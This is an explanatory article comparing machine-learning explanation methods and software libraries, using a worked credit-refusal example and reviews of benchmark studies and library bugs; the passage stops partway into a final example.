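# Comparing and choosing explainability methods and libraries

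## What explanation methods compute and what libraries add

Explainability is the branch of machine learning that studies how to explain why a model gave the output it did. Many models do far more arithmetic than anyone can follow, so the reason is rarely obvious, even to the people who built them. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and usually one input, and returns an account of the model's behaviour. An explanation library is a software package that implements such methods, measures of their quality, or both. Researchers have published dozens of methods, and two methods often give different accounts of the same output, so users have to choose between them.

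The context of use for an explanation is who needs it, what they will do with it, and the model, data and legal setting in which they do it. A lender whose model refuses some credit applications has three such contexts and, quite possibly, a budget for only one tool. A refused applicant wants to know why they were refused, and perhaps what to do about it. The lender's engineers want to know whether the model relies on something it shouldn't. A regulator is more likely to care how the model treats applicants in general.

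The law settles part of the question. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons given to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against them, so "length of residence" is enough. In the European Union, Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, as reproduced by Lawplayer, gives consumers a right to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic. Member states have had to apply the directive since 20 November 2026, according to the timetable in Regulation Tomorrow (2023). A list of four factors could satisfy the American commentary but,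 on a plain reading, fall short of the European directive.

Most of the methods below are local and post hoc. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as one refusal, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. A post hoc explanation starts from an already trained model, whereas some models are simple enough for people to read directly.

### One refusal, several sets of numbers

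Suppose the lender computes a risk score

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_1 x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the size of the loan in years of the applicant's income and $x_2$ is the number of payments the applicant missed last year. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 4. Someone who wants to borrow a full year's income and has missed two payments sits at (1, 2), scores 3 + 2 = 5, and gets a refusal. Several methods also need a baseline, meaning the reference input, or the replacement values, that stand for a feature being absent. Here the baseline is (0, 0), which scores 0.

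| Method | Question | Answer for (loan size, missed payments) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply does the score change with each feature, right here? | (5, 1) |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall if one feature goes to its baseline? | (5, 2) |
| LIME | Which simple weighted sum best matches the score around this input? | between (4, 1) and (5, 2), depending on a setting |
| Shapley values | How much does each feature add, averaged over every order of adding them? | (4, 1) |
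| Integrated Gradients | How much does each feature add along a straight line from the baseline? | (4, 1) |
| Counterfactual | Which nearby input would score 4? | loan size 0.8, or one missed payment |

All the methods except the counterfactual are feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its part in one output. The numbers differ because the methods compute different quantities, not because any row contains an error.

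### Gradients and occlusion

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature. At (1, 2) the slope for loan size is $3 + x_2 = 5$ and the slope for missed payments is $x_1 = 1$. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this to image classifiers. It approximated the score for a class near one image by a linear function of the pixels, and took the size of each slope as the pixel's importance. A small change to a pixel with a large slope changes the score a lot. The calculation needs only one backward pass through the network.

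The gradient also measures only how the output changes very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable function, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though only $x$ could have raised the output. A lender who uses decision trees has this problem everywhere, because a tree's output is a set of flat steps. Differing units also make gradients hard to compare. In the loan example, the 5 is per year of income and the 1 is per missed payment, so ranking them means little until someone decides how many missed payments are comparable to a year's income.

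Occlusion removes part of the input instead of nudging it slightly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a dog's face while a ball was still visible, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In the loan example, setting loan size to 0 lowers the score by 5, from 5 to 0, and setting missed payments to 0 lowers it by 2, from 5 to 3.

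Those falls add up to 7, which is more than the whole score. The product term $x_1 x_2$ is worth 2 and disappears when either feature is removed, so occlusion counts it twice. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that in tests that alter pixels, the score may drop simply because the altered picture is unlike anything in the network's training data. Occlusion raises the same concern here, since nobody applies for a loan of size zero and a real model's output for one may not mean much.

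### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the procedure first rewrites the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in a text or patches of an image, each either present or absent. It then switches off random subsets of the parts, runs the model on each altered input, weights the results by closeness to the original, and fits a simple model $g$ to them. In symbols, LIME picks

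$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $L$ is the mismatch between $f$ and $g$, $\pi_x$ is the closeness weighting and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity, for instance a cap on the number of words. The procedure needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

With two features there are four on/off combinations, and the loan model outputs 5 with both present, 3 with loan size only, and 0 for the other two. If all four count equally, the best-fitting linear model has slopes (4, 1). As the weighting concentrates on combinations closer to the original, the slopes approach (5, 2), which is the occlusion answer. The attribution therefore depends on how quickly the weights fall off with distance, which is a setting someone chooses. With equal weights, the fitted model also gives 4.5 for the original input, where the true output is 5.

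The strongest case for LIME is a debugging example of the kind the lender's engineers would want. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. They could not have found this problem from the accuracy figure alone. They also caution that a feature that matters near one input may not matter to the model overall, and that if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They propose giving users a more global view by showing them a small set of representative predictions, each with its explanation.

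### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Treat features as players. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

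The bracket is the amount feature $i$ adds to a set that lacks it, and the fraction in front is the chance that exactly this set comes before $i$ in a random ordering. Two features have two orderings. If loan size comes first, it adds 3 and missed payments then add 2. If missed payments come first, they add 0, because there is no loan for them to make riskier, and loan size then adds 5. Loan size averages (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and missed payments average (2 + 0)/2 = 1. These sum to the score of 5, with the disputed product term split equally between the two features.

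Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this into common use under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of amounts for the features, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the amounts must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's amount must not shrink if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Their Kernel SHAP is LIME's regression with different weights, which force the fit to be exact when all features are present and when none are. In the loan example, that constraint alone changes LIME's answer to (4, 1), regardless of the closeness setting.

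The theorem does not specify $v$, and choosing it causes much of the difficulty. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with an average, which can be taken in more than one way. Suppose the lender's past applicants come in two equally common types, (1, 2) and (0.5, 0), so that large loans and missed payments always go together. The average score is 3.25, which leaves 1.75 to divide between our applicant's two features. If absent features take values from the whole pool regardless of the features still present, the shares are (1, 0.75). If they take only values that occur alongside the features still present, the shares are (0.875, 0.875). Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, that the two conventions agree only when features are independent of one another. Features in credit data are seldom independent.

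Exact Shapley values also require the model's output for every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, software estimates the values by sampling or uses the structure of a particular kind of model. For example, TreeSHAP computes exact values for ensembles of decision trees in reasonable time.

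### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients repairs the short-sightedness of the plain gradient by collecting slopes along the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues define it for feature $i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

For the loan, the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) passes through $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$, where the slope is $3 + 2\alpha$ for loan size and $\alpha$ for missed payments. Over the line, these slopes average 4 and ½. Loan size changes by 1 and missed payments by 2, so the attributions are 4 × 1 = 4 and ½ × 2 = 1. They again sum to the difference between the scores at the input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

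Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree here only because of the example chosen. Sundararajan and colleagues give a case where they differ, the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values split the credit equally. For each method, a theorem shows that it is the only one with certain good properties. The two theorems do not contradict each other because they cover different families of methods. Integrated Gradients is unique among methods that follow a single path and treat interchangeable features alike, while Shapley values average over many paths. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is somewhat subjective.

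The choice of baseline probably matters more to the lender than the choice between these two methods. Moving it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values from (4, 1) to (0, 2). The new baseline compares the applicant with someone who asked for the same loan and never missed a payment, instead of someone who asked for no loan. That seems the fairer comparison to put in a refusal letter. The CFPB commentary allows a similar choice. For scoring systems, it accepts reasons chosen by how far the applicant fell below the average, either for people who just passed or for all applicants. These are in effect two baselines, and they can produce different lists of reasons.

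### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant may not care about shares of a score at all. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, ideally close to the original, for which the decision would be different. The standard illustration, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, is a loan refused on an income of £30,000 that the lender would have granted at £45,000. They wanted explanations that help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and they argued that none of this requires a tour of the model's insides. To find a counterfactual $x'$ with a desired output $y'$, they solve

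$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $d$ measures distance from the original input. In practice they keep raising $\lambda$, which makes missing the target more and more expensive, until the output is close enough to $y'$.

The loan applicant needs a score of 4 and would reach it with a loan of 0.8 years' income, or with one missed payment instead of two. In raw numbers, the smaller loan is the closer counterfactual, because it is a change of 0.2 rather than 1. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's typical spread in the data. If loan sizes typically vary by 0.1 and missed payments by 1, the changes become 2 and 1, so having one fewer missed payment is now closer. But the applicant can't act on that, because a missed payment can't be undone. Wachter and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend offering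 several counterfactuals, taking into account what the person can change.

In their own experiment, the results depended heavily on the choice of $d$. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distance, the search produced grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the scaled distance, it left the grade-point average unchanged and moved the exam score, in one case from 39 to 34. For the black students it also changed race, which is evidence that the model's output depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues think statistics over many decisions are likely to work better than explanations of single decisions for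 a regulator looking for discrimination.

### Models readable by design

The lender could also skip post hoc explanation and use a model that people can read. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that it should do so for serious decisions, because a post hoc explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, meaning it cannot fully reflect what the model computes. An explanation that did could replace the model, so any post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If explanations are right 90% of the time, a person given one cannot tell whether theirs is in the other 10%. An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race, so an explanation based on race could track the predictions well and still misdescribe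 how the model makes them.

This criticism applies most to methods such as LIME that replace the model with a simpler one. A gradient or a counterfactual, by contrast, is an exact statement of one narrow fact about the model, such as "At 0.8 years' income you would have scored 4". But such statements are incomplete. Rudin makes this criticism too, citing an image classifier whose highlighted regions looked essentially the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

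Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate, arguing that for structured data with meaningful features there is often no significant difference. For example, COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict re-arrest, needs more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model using only age and number of past crimes is about as accurate. Lundberg and Lee, by contrast, start from the premise that the highest accuracy on large modern datasets often comes from complex models. Credit data are structured in the same way as the COMPAS data, so a lender can easily check Rudin's claim by training both kinds of model and comparing them.

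Explaining a readable model can still require choices. The product term in $3x_1 + x_1 x_2$ clearly adds 2 to the applicant's score, but the formula doesn't determine whether to attribute those 2 points to the loan or to the missed payments. A lender who must name principal reasons still needs a rule for that.

### What a library adds

A competent programmer could write most of these methods in an afternoon, but people still use libraries because they add useful features. For example, Captum (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) is a library from Facebook AI for neural networks built in PyTorch, a widely used programming framework. All its methods share one interface, so switching from Integrated Gradients to occlusion takes little rewriting. It also splits large inputs into pieces that fit in memory and spreads the work over several processors. Integrated Gradients on a single image,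 with 2,990 steps along the path, took about 42 seconds on one graphics processor and 15 on eight. Captum also includes an interactive tool for plotting the results.

The first thing for the lender to check is which models a library supports. Captum's methods are for PyTorch models, so if the lender's model is an ensemble of decision trees, a library with TreeSHAP is a more natural starting point.

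Default settings deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and a default is an assumption that users may not notice they are making. They report that many implementations of gradient-based methods use a baseline of all zeros. In the loan example, the choice of baseline determines whether the attributions are (4, 1) or (0, 2). Kokhlikyan and colleagues tell users to choose the baseline carefully themselves. The number of steps has a smaller effect. Software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients with a sum over a finite number of steps. With 20 steps, and the slope taken at the end of each, the loan attributions are (4.05, 1.05) instead of (4, 1).

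Some libraries produce explanations, some score them, and Captum does both. A scoring library takes an explanation, the model and the data, and returns a number for some quality such as faithfulness. Besides its attribution methods, Captum has one measure of how well attributions predict the effect of changing the input and another of how much they change when the input changes slightly. A lender whose library only produces explanations will get a ranked list of reasons for every refusal, but will need other software to test whether the list is good enough to include in the refusal letter.

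## Comparing libraries by their documented features

The easiest way to compare explanation libraries is to read their documentation and record the same facts about each one, such as the methods it offers, the models and data it accepts, its licence and the date of its last release. The resulting catalogue is mainly useful for ruling out libraries. A lender that uses decision trees, for instance, can rule out Captum without installing it. But the accuracy of each entry depends on the quality of the documentation, and a new release can make an entry wrong.

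### The XAI Toolsheet

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, designed a template for this kind of catalogue called the XAI Toolsheet (XAI is short for explainable AI). *Making It Easier to Compare the Tools for Explainable AI* describes how the researchers developed it by reviewing 152 tools published between 2015 and 2021. No central list of these tools existed, so they searched papers, preprints, company blogs and GitHub. They settled on 22 dimensions, which should fit on one page per tool.

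Eight of these are metadata, basic facts such as the developer, the cost, the licence and the machine-learning software the tool works with. Another eight cover utility, or whether the tool can do the job. They include the type of data, whether the explanations are local or global, and whether the methods need a particular kind of model. The remaining six cover usability, or how easily people can understand the explanations. They include whether the tool produces plots or plain English and whether it adapts its explanations to different readers. That last feature would matter to a lender that has to satisfy applicants, engineers and a regulator.

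The argument for the toolsheet starts from "choice overload", the idea that people who face too many options choose badly or avoid choosing. Partnership on AI adds that a company may pick a tool merely to prove that it made an effort. That seems plausible, but it cites general studies of choice and gives no evidence about people choosing explanation tools. Toolsheets could also worsen the overload, because covering all 152 tools would take 3,344 entries, which is a lot to read unless someone puts them in a database that users can filter.

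Partnership on AI planned to publish such a database and to test the dimensions on developers and users. According to its *Evaluating Ethical AI Tools* (2022), a workshop on 12 July 2022 was to collect feedback on the framework before publication. Its *Call for Participation in PAI's XAI Toolsheet Interview Study* (2022) then offered practitioners $50 each for hour-long interviews between August and October. Partnership on AI seems to have published neither the interview results nor the database. The 22 dimensions are therefore its researchers' best guess at what users need to know, and anyone who wants a toolsheet has to fill it in themselves.

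The closest public substitute may be the *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Partnership on AI had hoped to share its database with the OECD, and the catalogue does carry Partnership on AI's name. But one entry lists a tool as supporting fairness checks, and the listing relies on what "the repository/PyPI descriptions indicate", which is the project's own description of itself. A notice on the same page warns that the OECD has not vetted the tools.

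### Scoring upkeep and coverage

In *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) went further than the toolsheet by scoring how well projects were maintained and by running some of the software. Their survey covers only libraries with at least one measure of explanation quality, and it describes the field as of late 2022.

A GitHub search on 1 December 2022 found 48 repositories. The review also covered the first two pages of results from general web searches and the 2022 programme of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. GitHub projects were excluded if they had no paper and a poor introductory file, and web results were excluded if they had no freely available source code. Two people checked every result. Of the 17 libraries left, 12 only evaluate explanations and five, including Captum and IBM's AI Explainability 360, mainly produce them.

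Each library received three scores from 0 to 5:

| Score | Points for |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | more than three code changes on more than three days (2); a change in the last six months (2); numbered releases (1) |
| Community | instructions for outside contributors (2) or a leaderboard (1); answers to some reported problems (2) or all of them (3) |
| Documentation | a link to a paper or website (1); installation and usage instructions (1); comments in the code (1) or formal documentation (2); examples or tutorials (1) |

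Captum got 5-5-5 and AI Explainability 360 got 5-4-5. Doctor XAvIer, research code for explaining diagnoses made from conversations between doctors and patients, got 0-0-0. Anyone can repeat this scoring, and a lender that sends refusal letters every day should be wary of a library with a zero for maintenance. But a library gets points for having a tutorial or a release, whatever its quality. Ablation, which had eight stars on GitHub (a rough sign of interest), tied with Quantus, which had 271.

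Le and colleagues sorted the 86 measures they found under 12 criteria for a good explanation. Most assessed faithfulness, robustness (how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly), or agreement with what people already believe about the subject. No library covered more than six criteria, and five criteria had no measure in any library. One of those five was relevance to users' needs, which Le and colleagues think may be better studied with people than scored automatically. The measures also concentrated on feature attributions, including heatmaps, which are attributions drawn over an image. Only five of 13 types of explanation had any measure, and counterfactuals had none.

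### One measure, four sets of numbers

Le and colleagues then tested whether a measure gives the same result in different libraries. They chose infidelity, because it had the most implementations. It changes the input by a random amount $I$, uses the explanation to predict the change in the model's output, and averages the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(f, x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

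Here $\Phi(f, x)$ is the explanation, and lower is better. The formula doesn't specify how to draw $I$, and the choice can change the result greatly. In the loan example, the score was $3x_1 + x_1 x_2$, the applicant sat at (1, 2), and the gradient there was (5, 1). If $I$ lowers both features by 0.1, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.6 and the true fall is 0.59, so the squared error is 0.0001. If $I$ lowers both to zero, the gradient predicts a fall of 7 and the true fall is 5, so the squared error is 4, which is 40,000 times larger for the same explanation of the same prediction.

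Le and colleagues explained a network's prediction for one image of a handwritten digit using Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, and GradientShap, which approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients. They scored the three explanations with the original infidelity code and with three libraries, all on default settings.

| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Plain gradient |
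|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

All four implementations of infidelity rank the explanations in the same order, which is reassuring, although one image is limited evidence. They disagree about the gaps between scores: Captum scores GradientShap close to the plain gradient, while the other three score it close to Integrated Gradients. Le and colleagues attribute the discrepancies to different default ways of changing the input. They advise comparing scores only within one library, and ask researchers to report the library version and settings with any score. A feature catalogue would not show these differences, because it would record only that all three libraries offer infidelity.

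Better documentation could help. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a card on which the inventors of a quality measure would state its assumptions, when it fails, and how a method could score well without being any better. The toolsheet has no equivalent field for a library's known failures. Gipiškis and Kurasova accept that even a well-designed card can fail if people don't adopt it, and the toolsheet's history suggests this concern is justified.

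### Libraries in 2026

Python users usually install these libraries from PyPI, Python's public package index, where each project publishes its own description. In early November 2026, the current version of SHAP there was 0.54.1, signed on 16 October. *shap 0.51.0* (Lundberg, 2026) lists the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. Captum, the library from Kokhlikyan and colleagues, was at version 0.9.0 in July, according to its PyPI page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*. That version came out on 17 April.

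InterpretML differs from both in that it trains models that are readable by design, as well as explaining models that are not. As of May 2026, its latest release was 0.7.8, from 17 March, according to piwheels' *interpret-core*. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists its licence as MIT.

AI Explainability 360 has the broadest stated scope. OECD's *AI Explainability 360* describes it as an open-source library for explaining datasets as well as models, and OECD's *IBM AI Explainability 360* reports eight algorithms. Yusof's *AI Explainability 360 toolkit* (2025) adds that it handles time series.

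| Library | Methods | Data | Models | Licence | Release (as of) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Shapley values, exact for tree ensembles and estimated for models in general | Tabular, text, images | XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, scikit-learn, PySpark, TensorFlow, Keras, some PyTorch; slower for any other model | MIT | 0.54.1 (November 2026) |
| Captum | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, Shapley sampling, influence of training examples, others | Images, text and other PyTorch inputs | PyTorch only | BSD | 0.9.0 (July 2026) |
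| InterpretML | Readable models; post hoc explanations | Tabular | Its own models, or any black box | MIT | 0.7.8 (May 2026) |
| AI Explainability 360 | Eight algorithms, plus quality measures | Tabular, text, images, time series | scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras | Open source | 0.2.1 (late 2022) |

Le and colleagues examined version 0.2.1 of AI Explainability 360, so their review doesn't show the state of the project today. A lender attracted by the library's scope would need to check its repository first. A buyer would also need to check the licences and release dates of four other explanation libraries, Alibi, OmniXAI, DALEX and Zennit. Le and colleagues gave Shapash 5-5-5 at version 2.2.0, and it has since reached 2.8.0, according to NewReleases' *github MAIF/shapash 2.8.0*.

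SHAP is the obvious candidate for the lender with decision trees, and InterpretML is worth considering if the lender is willing to replace the model.

A library with few recent releases may still be maintained. In 2025 InterpretML had 13 releases, SHAP had seven (one of them to fix a botched release from the same day), and Captum had one, but none of these projects was abandoned. The R package treeshap, which computes Shapley values for tree models, had no releases between January 2024 and April 2026, according to ModelOriented's *NEWS*. Anyone who required a release every six months would have ruled it out in the summer of 2024. Its developers later added support for another kind of model and repaired the package's link to XGBoost.

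An active project can also drop a feature. Captum's PyPI page now lists Captum Insights, the interactive plotting tool from the 2020 paper, as retired after version 0.8.0 and no longer supported. Someone relying on the paper, or on a catalogue based on it, would expect a tool that the current version lacks.

Software catalogues can list different licences for the same library. Anaconda, which distributes Python packages, lists Captum (Kokhlikyan and colleagues) as BSD-3-Clause. Cloudsmith, another software distributor, lists it as BSD-1-Clause, which has fewer conditions. Both licences are permissive, so the difference would probably not matter to a lender. But a project can change its licence between releases, so the lender's lawyers should still read the licence file in the exact release the lender plans to install.

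### A short toolsheet for SHAP

Since Partnership on AI's database is missing, here is a shortened toolsheet for SHAP, based on the project's own descriptions.

| Group | Dimension | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Tool type | Python package |
| | Developers | Mainly Su-In Lee's lab at the University of Washington, and Microsoft Research |
| | Intended users | People in information technology and scientific research |
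| | Licence | MIT |
| Utility | Type of dataset | Tabular, text, images |
| | Time of explanation | After training |
| | Scope | Local; plots combine many local explanations into a global picture |
| | Dependence on model class | Fast versions for trees, neural networks and linear models; a slower one for any model |
| | Problem type | Classification and regression |
| Usability | Explanation type | Numbers and plots |
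| | Enhancing features | Values for pairs of features acting together |
| | User-specific explanations | None on the package page |
| | Guidance for use | Notes on which versions are exact, approximate or slow |

This should suit the lender's engineers. The refused applicant is not an intended user, and there are no user-specific explanations, so someone at the lender will have to turn numbers and plots into a letter. The row for features acting together could also be useful, because the loan score contains a pair of features that do so.

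However, none of the 22 dimensions covers default settings, not even the baseline, which determined the attributions in the loan example. SHAP takes its baseline from background data, typically past cases that the user supplies, and sometimes uses only a sample of them. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, versions since 0.52.0, released in May 2026, log a message when this happens. A lender using an older version could easily have had a different baseline from the one it thought it had chosen.

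The toolsheet also has a field for the year a tool came out but none for its version, so a faulty release and its repaired successor get the same sheet. In March 2025, SHAP's developers fixed a fault, which arose with newer versions of scikit-learn, that produced incorrect values for tree models when data were missing. Applicants often leave fields blank, so a lender using SHAP with one of those versions might have given people the wrong reasons for refusing them a loan. The May 2026 release fixed a related fault, so that SHAP's GPU code now sends missing values down the same branch as the original XGBoost model does. SHAP's developers deserve credit for publishing these faults, since a library that doesn't publish its own may have just as many.

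Even a flawless release would guarantee only that the software computes Shapley values as intended. The lender has to test the model to learn whether the resulting list of reasons matches what the model relies on, and ask applicants to learn whether the list helps someone who was refused. The OECD entry for AI Explainability 360 has a space for users to describe their experience with the library, but it is empty.

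## Running the same method in different libraries

Libraries that offer Integrated Gradients usually return the same numbers for the same model and input. When they don't, the cause may be a default setting or a bug, and the output alone rarely shows which.

### Two explanations of the same heart traces

*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) reports the most striking mismatch. The team searched GitHub in December 2025 for software that explains models of time series, such as heart traces or audio, and found 589 repositories after removing duplicates. Dropping the least-used ones left 115. Six libraries remained after the team also excluded projects that didn't claim to support time series, had too few methods and measures, couldn't be installed as a Python package, or lacked a paper or usable instructions.

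The six libraries offer 51 methods, but Peter and colleagues could compare only five across libraries: the plain gradient, occlusion, feature ablation (which, like occlusion, removes parts of the input), deconvolution (which passes a signal backwards through the network) and Integrated Gradients. For the comparison, they trained a network using 3,316 recordings to detect right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal. The network classified 96.98% of its test cases correctly.

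They ran Integrated Gradients on this network twice, once with TSInterpret, which calls Captum, and once with SIGN-XAI-2, which builds on the Zennit library. Both runs used a zero baseline and 50 steps. Over 443 test cases, the mean rank correlation between the two sets of attributions was −0.14, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. No case had a correlation above 0.5. (The stated size of the test set is a tenth of 3,316 recordings, which would be 332 cases, not 443, but a miscount is unlikely to explain a negative correlation.) The runs agreed more on the most important points. Their top 5% lists had an overlap score of 0.26, meaning about 41% of the points on one list were also on the other, compared with about 5% for random lists.

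The other four methods gave identical explanations in both libraries.

In the example that Peter and colleagues plotted, only the Zennit run highlighted the M-shaped pattern that cardiologists look for in this condition. That match alone isn't enough reason to trust Zennit, because the network may have learned to use some other part of the trace. In that case, the less medically sensible explanation would be the faithful one.

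Peter and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the mismatch. Since the plain gradient and occlusion matched, both libraries were probably explaining the same output of the same network, so the cause is probably specific to Integrated Gradients. They conclude that explanations can depend on the implementation, but that their results do not establish how common this is. One mismatch among five methods, on one network, is too little to estimate a rate. The only quality measure they could compare across libraries gave consistent values, unlike the infidelity scores that Le and colleagues compared.

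### Sixteen hundred small networks

An earlier and larger comparison had more reassuring results. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) checked their own R library against the Python libraries captum, zennit, innvestigate, deeplift and shap. They gave each of 32 network designs 50 sets of random weights, then ran 16 random inputs through each of the resulting 1,600 networks. They treated differences of up to $10^{-6}$ as rounding error.

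Most results matched. For Integrated Gradients, innsight agreed with both Captum and Zennit, the two libraries used for the conflicting heart-trace explanations. I therefore suspect that the conflict is more likely to come from the settings or the extra code in TSInterpret and SIGN-XAI-2 than from the core of either library.

But Koenen and Wright tested 2023 versions on shallow, untrained networks, so their tests don't rule out faults that appear only in newer versions or deeper networks.

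Most of the mismatches they found involved two other methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the units in the layer below, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. It repeats this until it reaches the input. DeepLIFT also works backwards, but it divides the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a baseline. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT's results over many baselines to approximate Shapley values.

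| Method | Where results differed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | deeplift | Takes the slope at the middle of each step, not the end |
| DeepLIFT | Some networks with tanh units | Rounding where the units had nearly stopped responding; errors up to $10^{-3}$ |
| DeepSHAP | shap | Treats max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest of several values, differently |
| LRP, α-β rule | innvestigate | Splits a layer's constant term into positive and negative parts differently |

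The first difference is harmless because it shrinks toward zero as steps are added. In the loan example, 20 steps with end-of-step slopes gave (4.05, 1.05), while middle-of-step slopes give exactly (4, 1). Adding steps can't remove the differences for DeepSHAP and LRP, because the libraries follow different rules under the same name.

### The DeepLIFT fault in Captum

Captum's version of DeepLIFT had a more serious problem. A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then applies the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities. The DeepLIFT paper suggests explaining the logits and then normalising, which means subtracting each feature's average contribution over all the classes. Captum instead normalised explanations of the softmax outputs but not explanations of the logits.

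Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, found a fault in Captum's default treatment of softmax outputs by using a hand-built network in which some features add the same amount to every logit. Such features cannot affect the probabilities, so they should get no credit. The mask error, which penalises credit given to them, was 62.9 with the default, 0.991 with plain logits, and 0 with normalised logits. On networks trained for the same task, the error with the default was only 0.002, so someone testing an ordinary model could easily have missed the fault.

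Users had noticed a symptom years earlier. In a December 2020 discussion, reposted as Lightrun's *pytorch captum large deeplift delta with bert explicit softmax init*, one user had to replace the softmax rule with the rule for other nonlinear units before the attributions added up correctly.

In a June 2026 copy of Captum's source code, the softmax rule no longer includes the faulty normalisation step. It is less clear which release first included the change. The notes for version 0.8.0, from March 2025, don't mention it, and the next release was 0.9.0 in April 2026. It is worth checking the softmax function in any copy of 0.8.0 or older.

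Explaining softmax outputs can still mislead. Suppose a lender's network has a refusal logit of $x_1 + c$ and an approval logit of $c$, with $x_1 = c = 1$ and a baseline of zero. The probability of refusal rises from 0.5 to 0.731, entirely because of $x_1$. The current rule divides that rise of 0.231 by the change in the refusal logit, 2, and so attributes about 0.116 each to $x_1$ and $c$, even though $c$ has no effect on the probability. With logits, the contributions to refusal are (1, 1). Normalising them by subtracting the averages over both classes, (0.5, 1), leaves (0.5, 0), which correctly gives $c$ a contribution of zero. Captum's DeepLIFT has no option for this normalisation, so users have to do it themselves.

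### Settings that change the ranking

Even faultless code can rank features in opposite orders, depending on a setting. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$$

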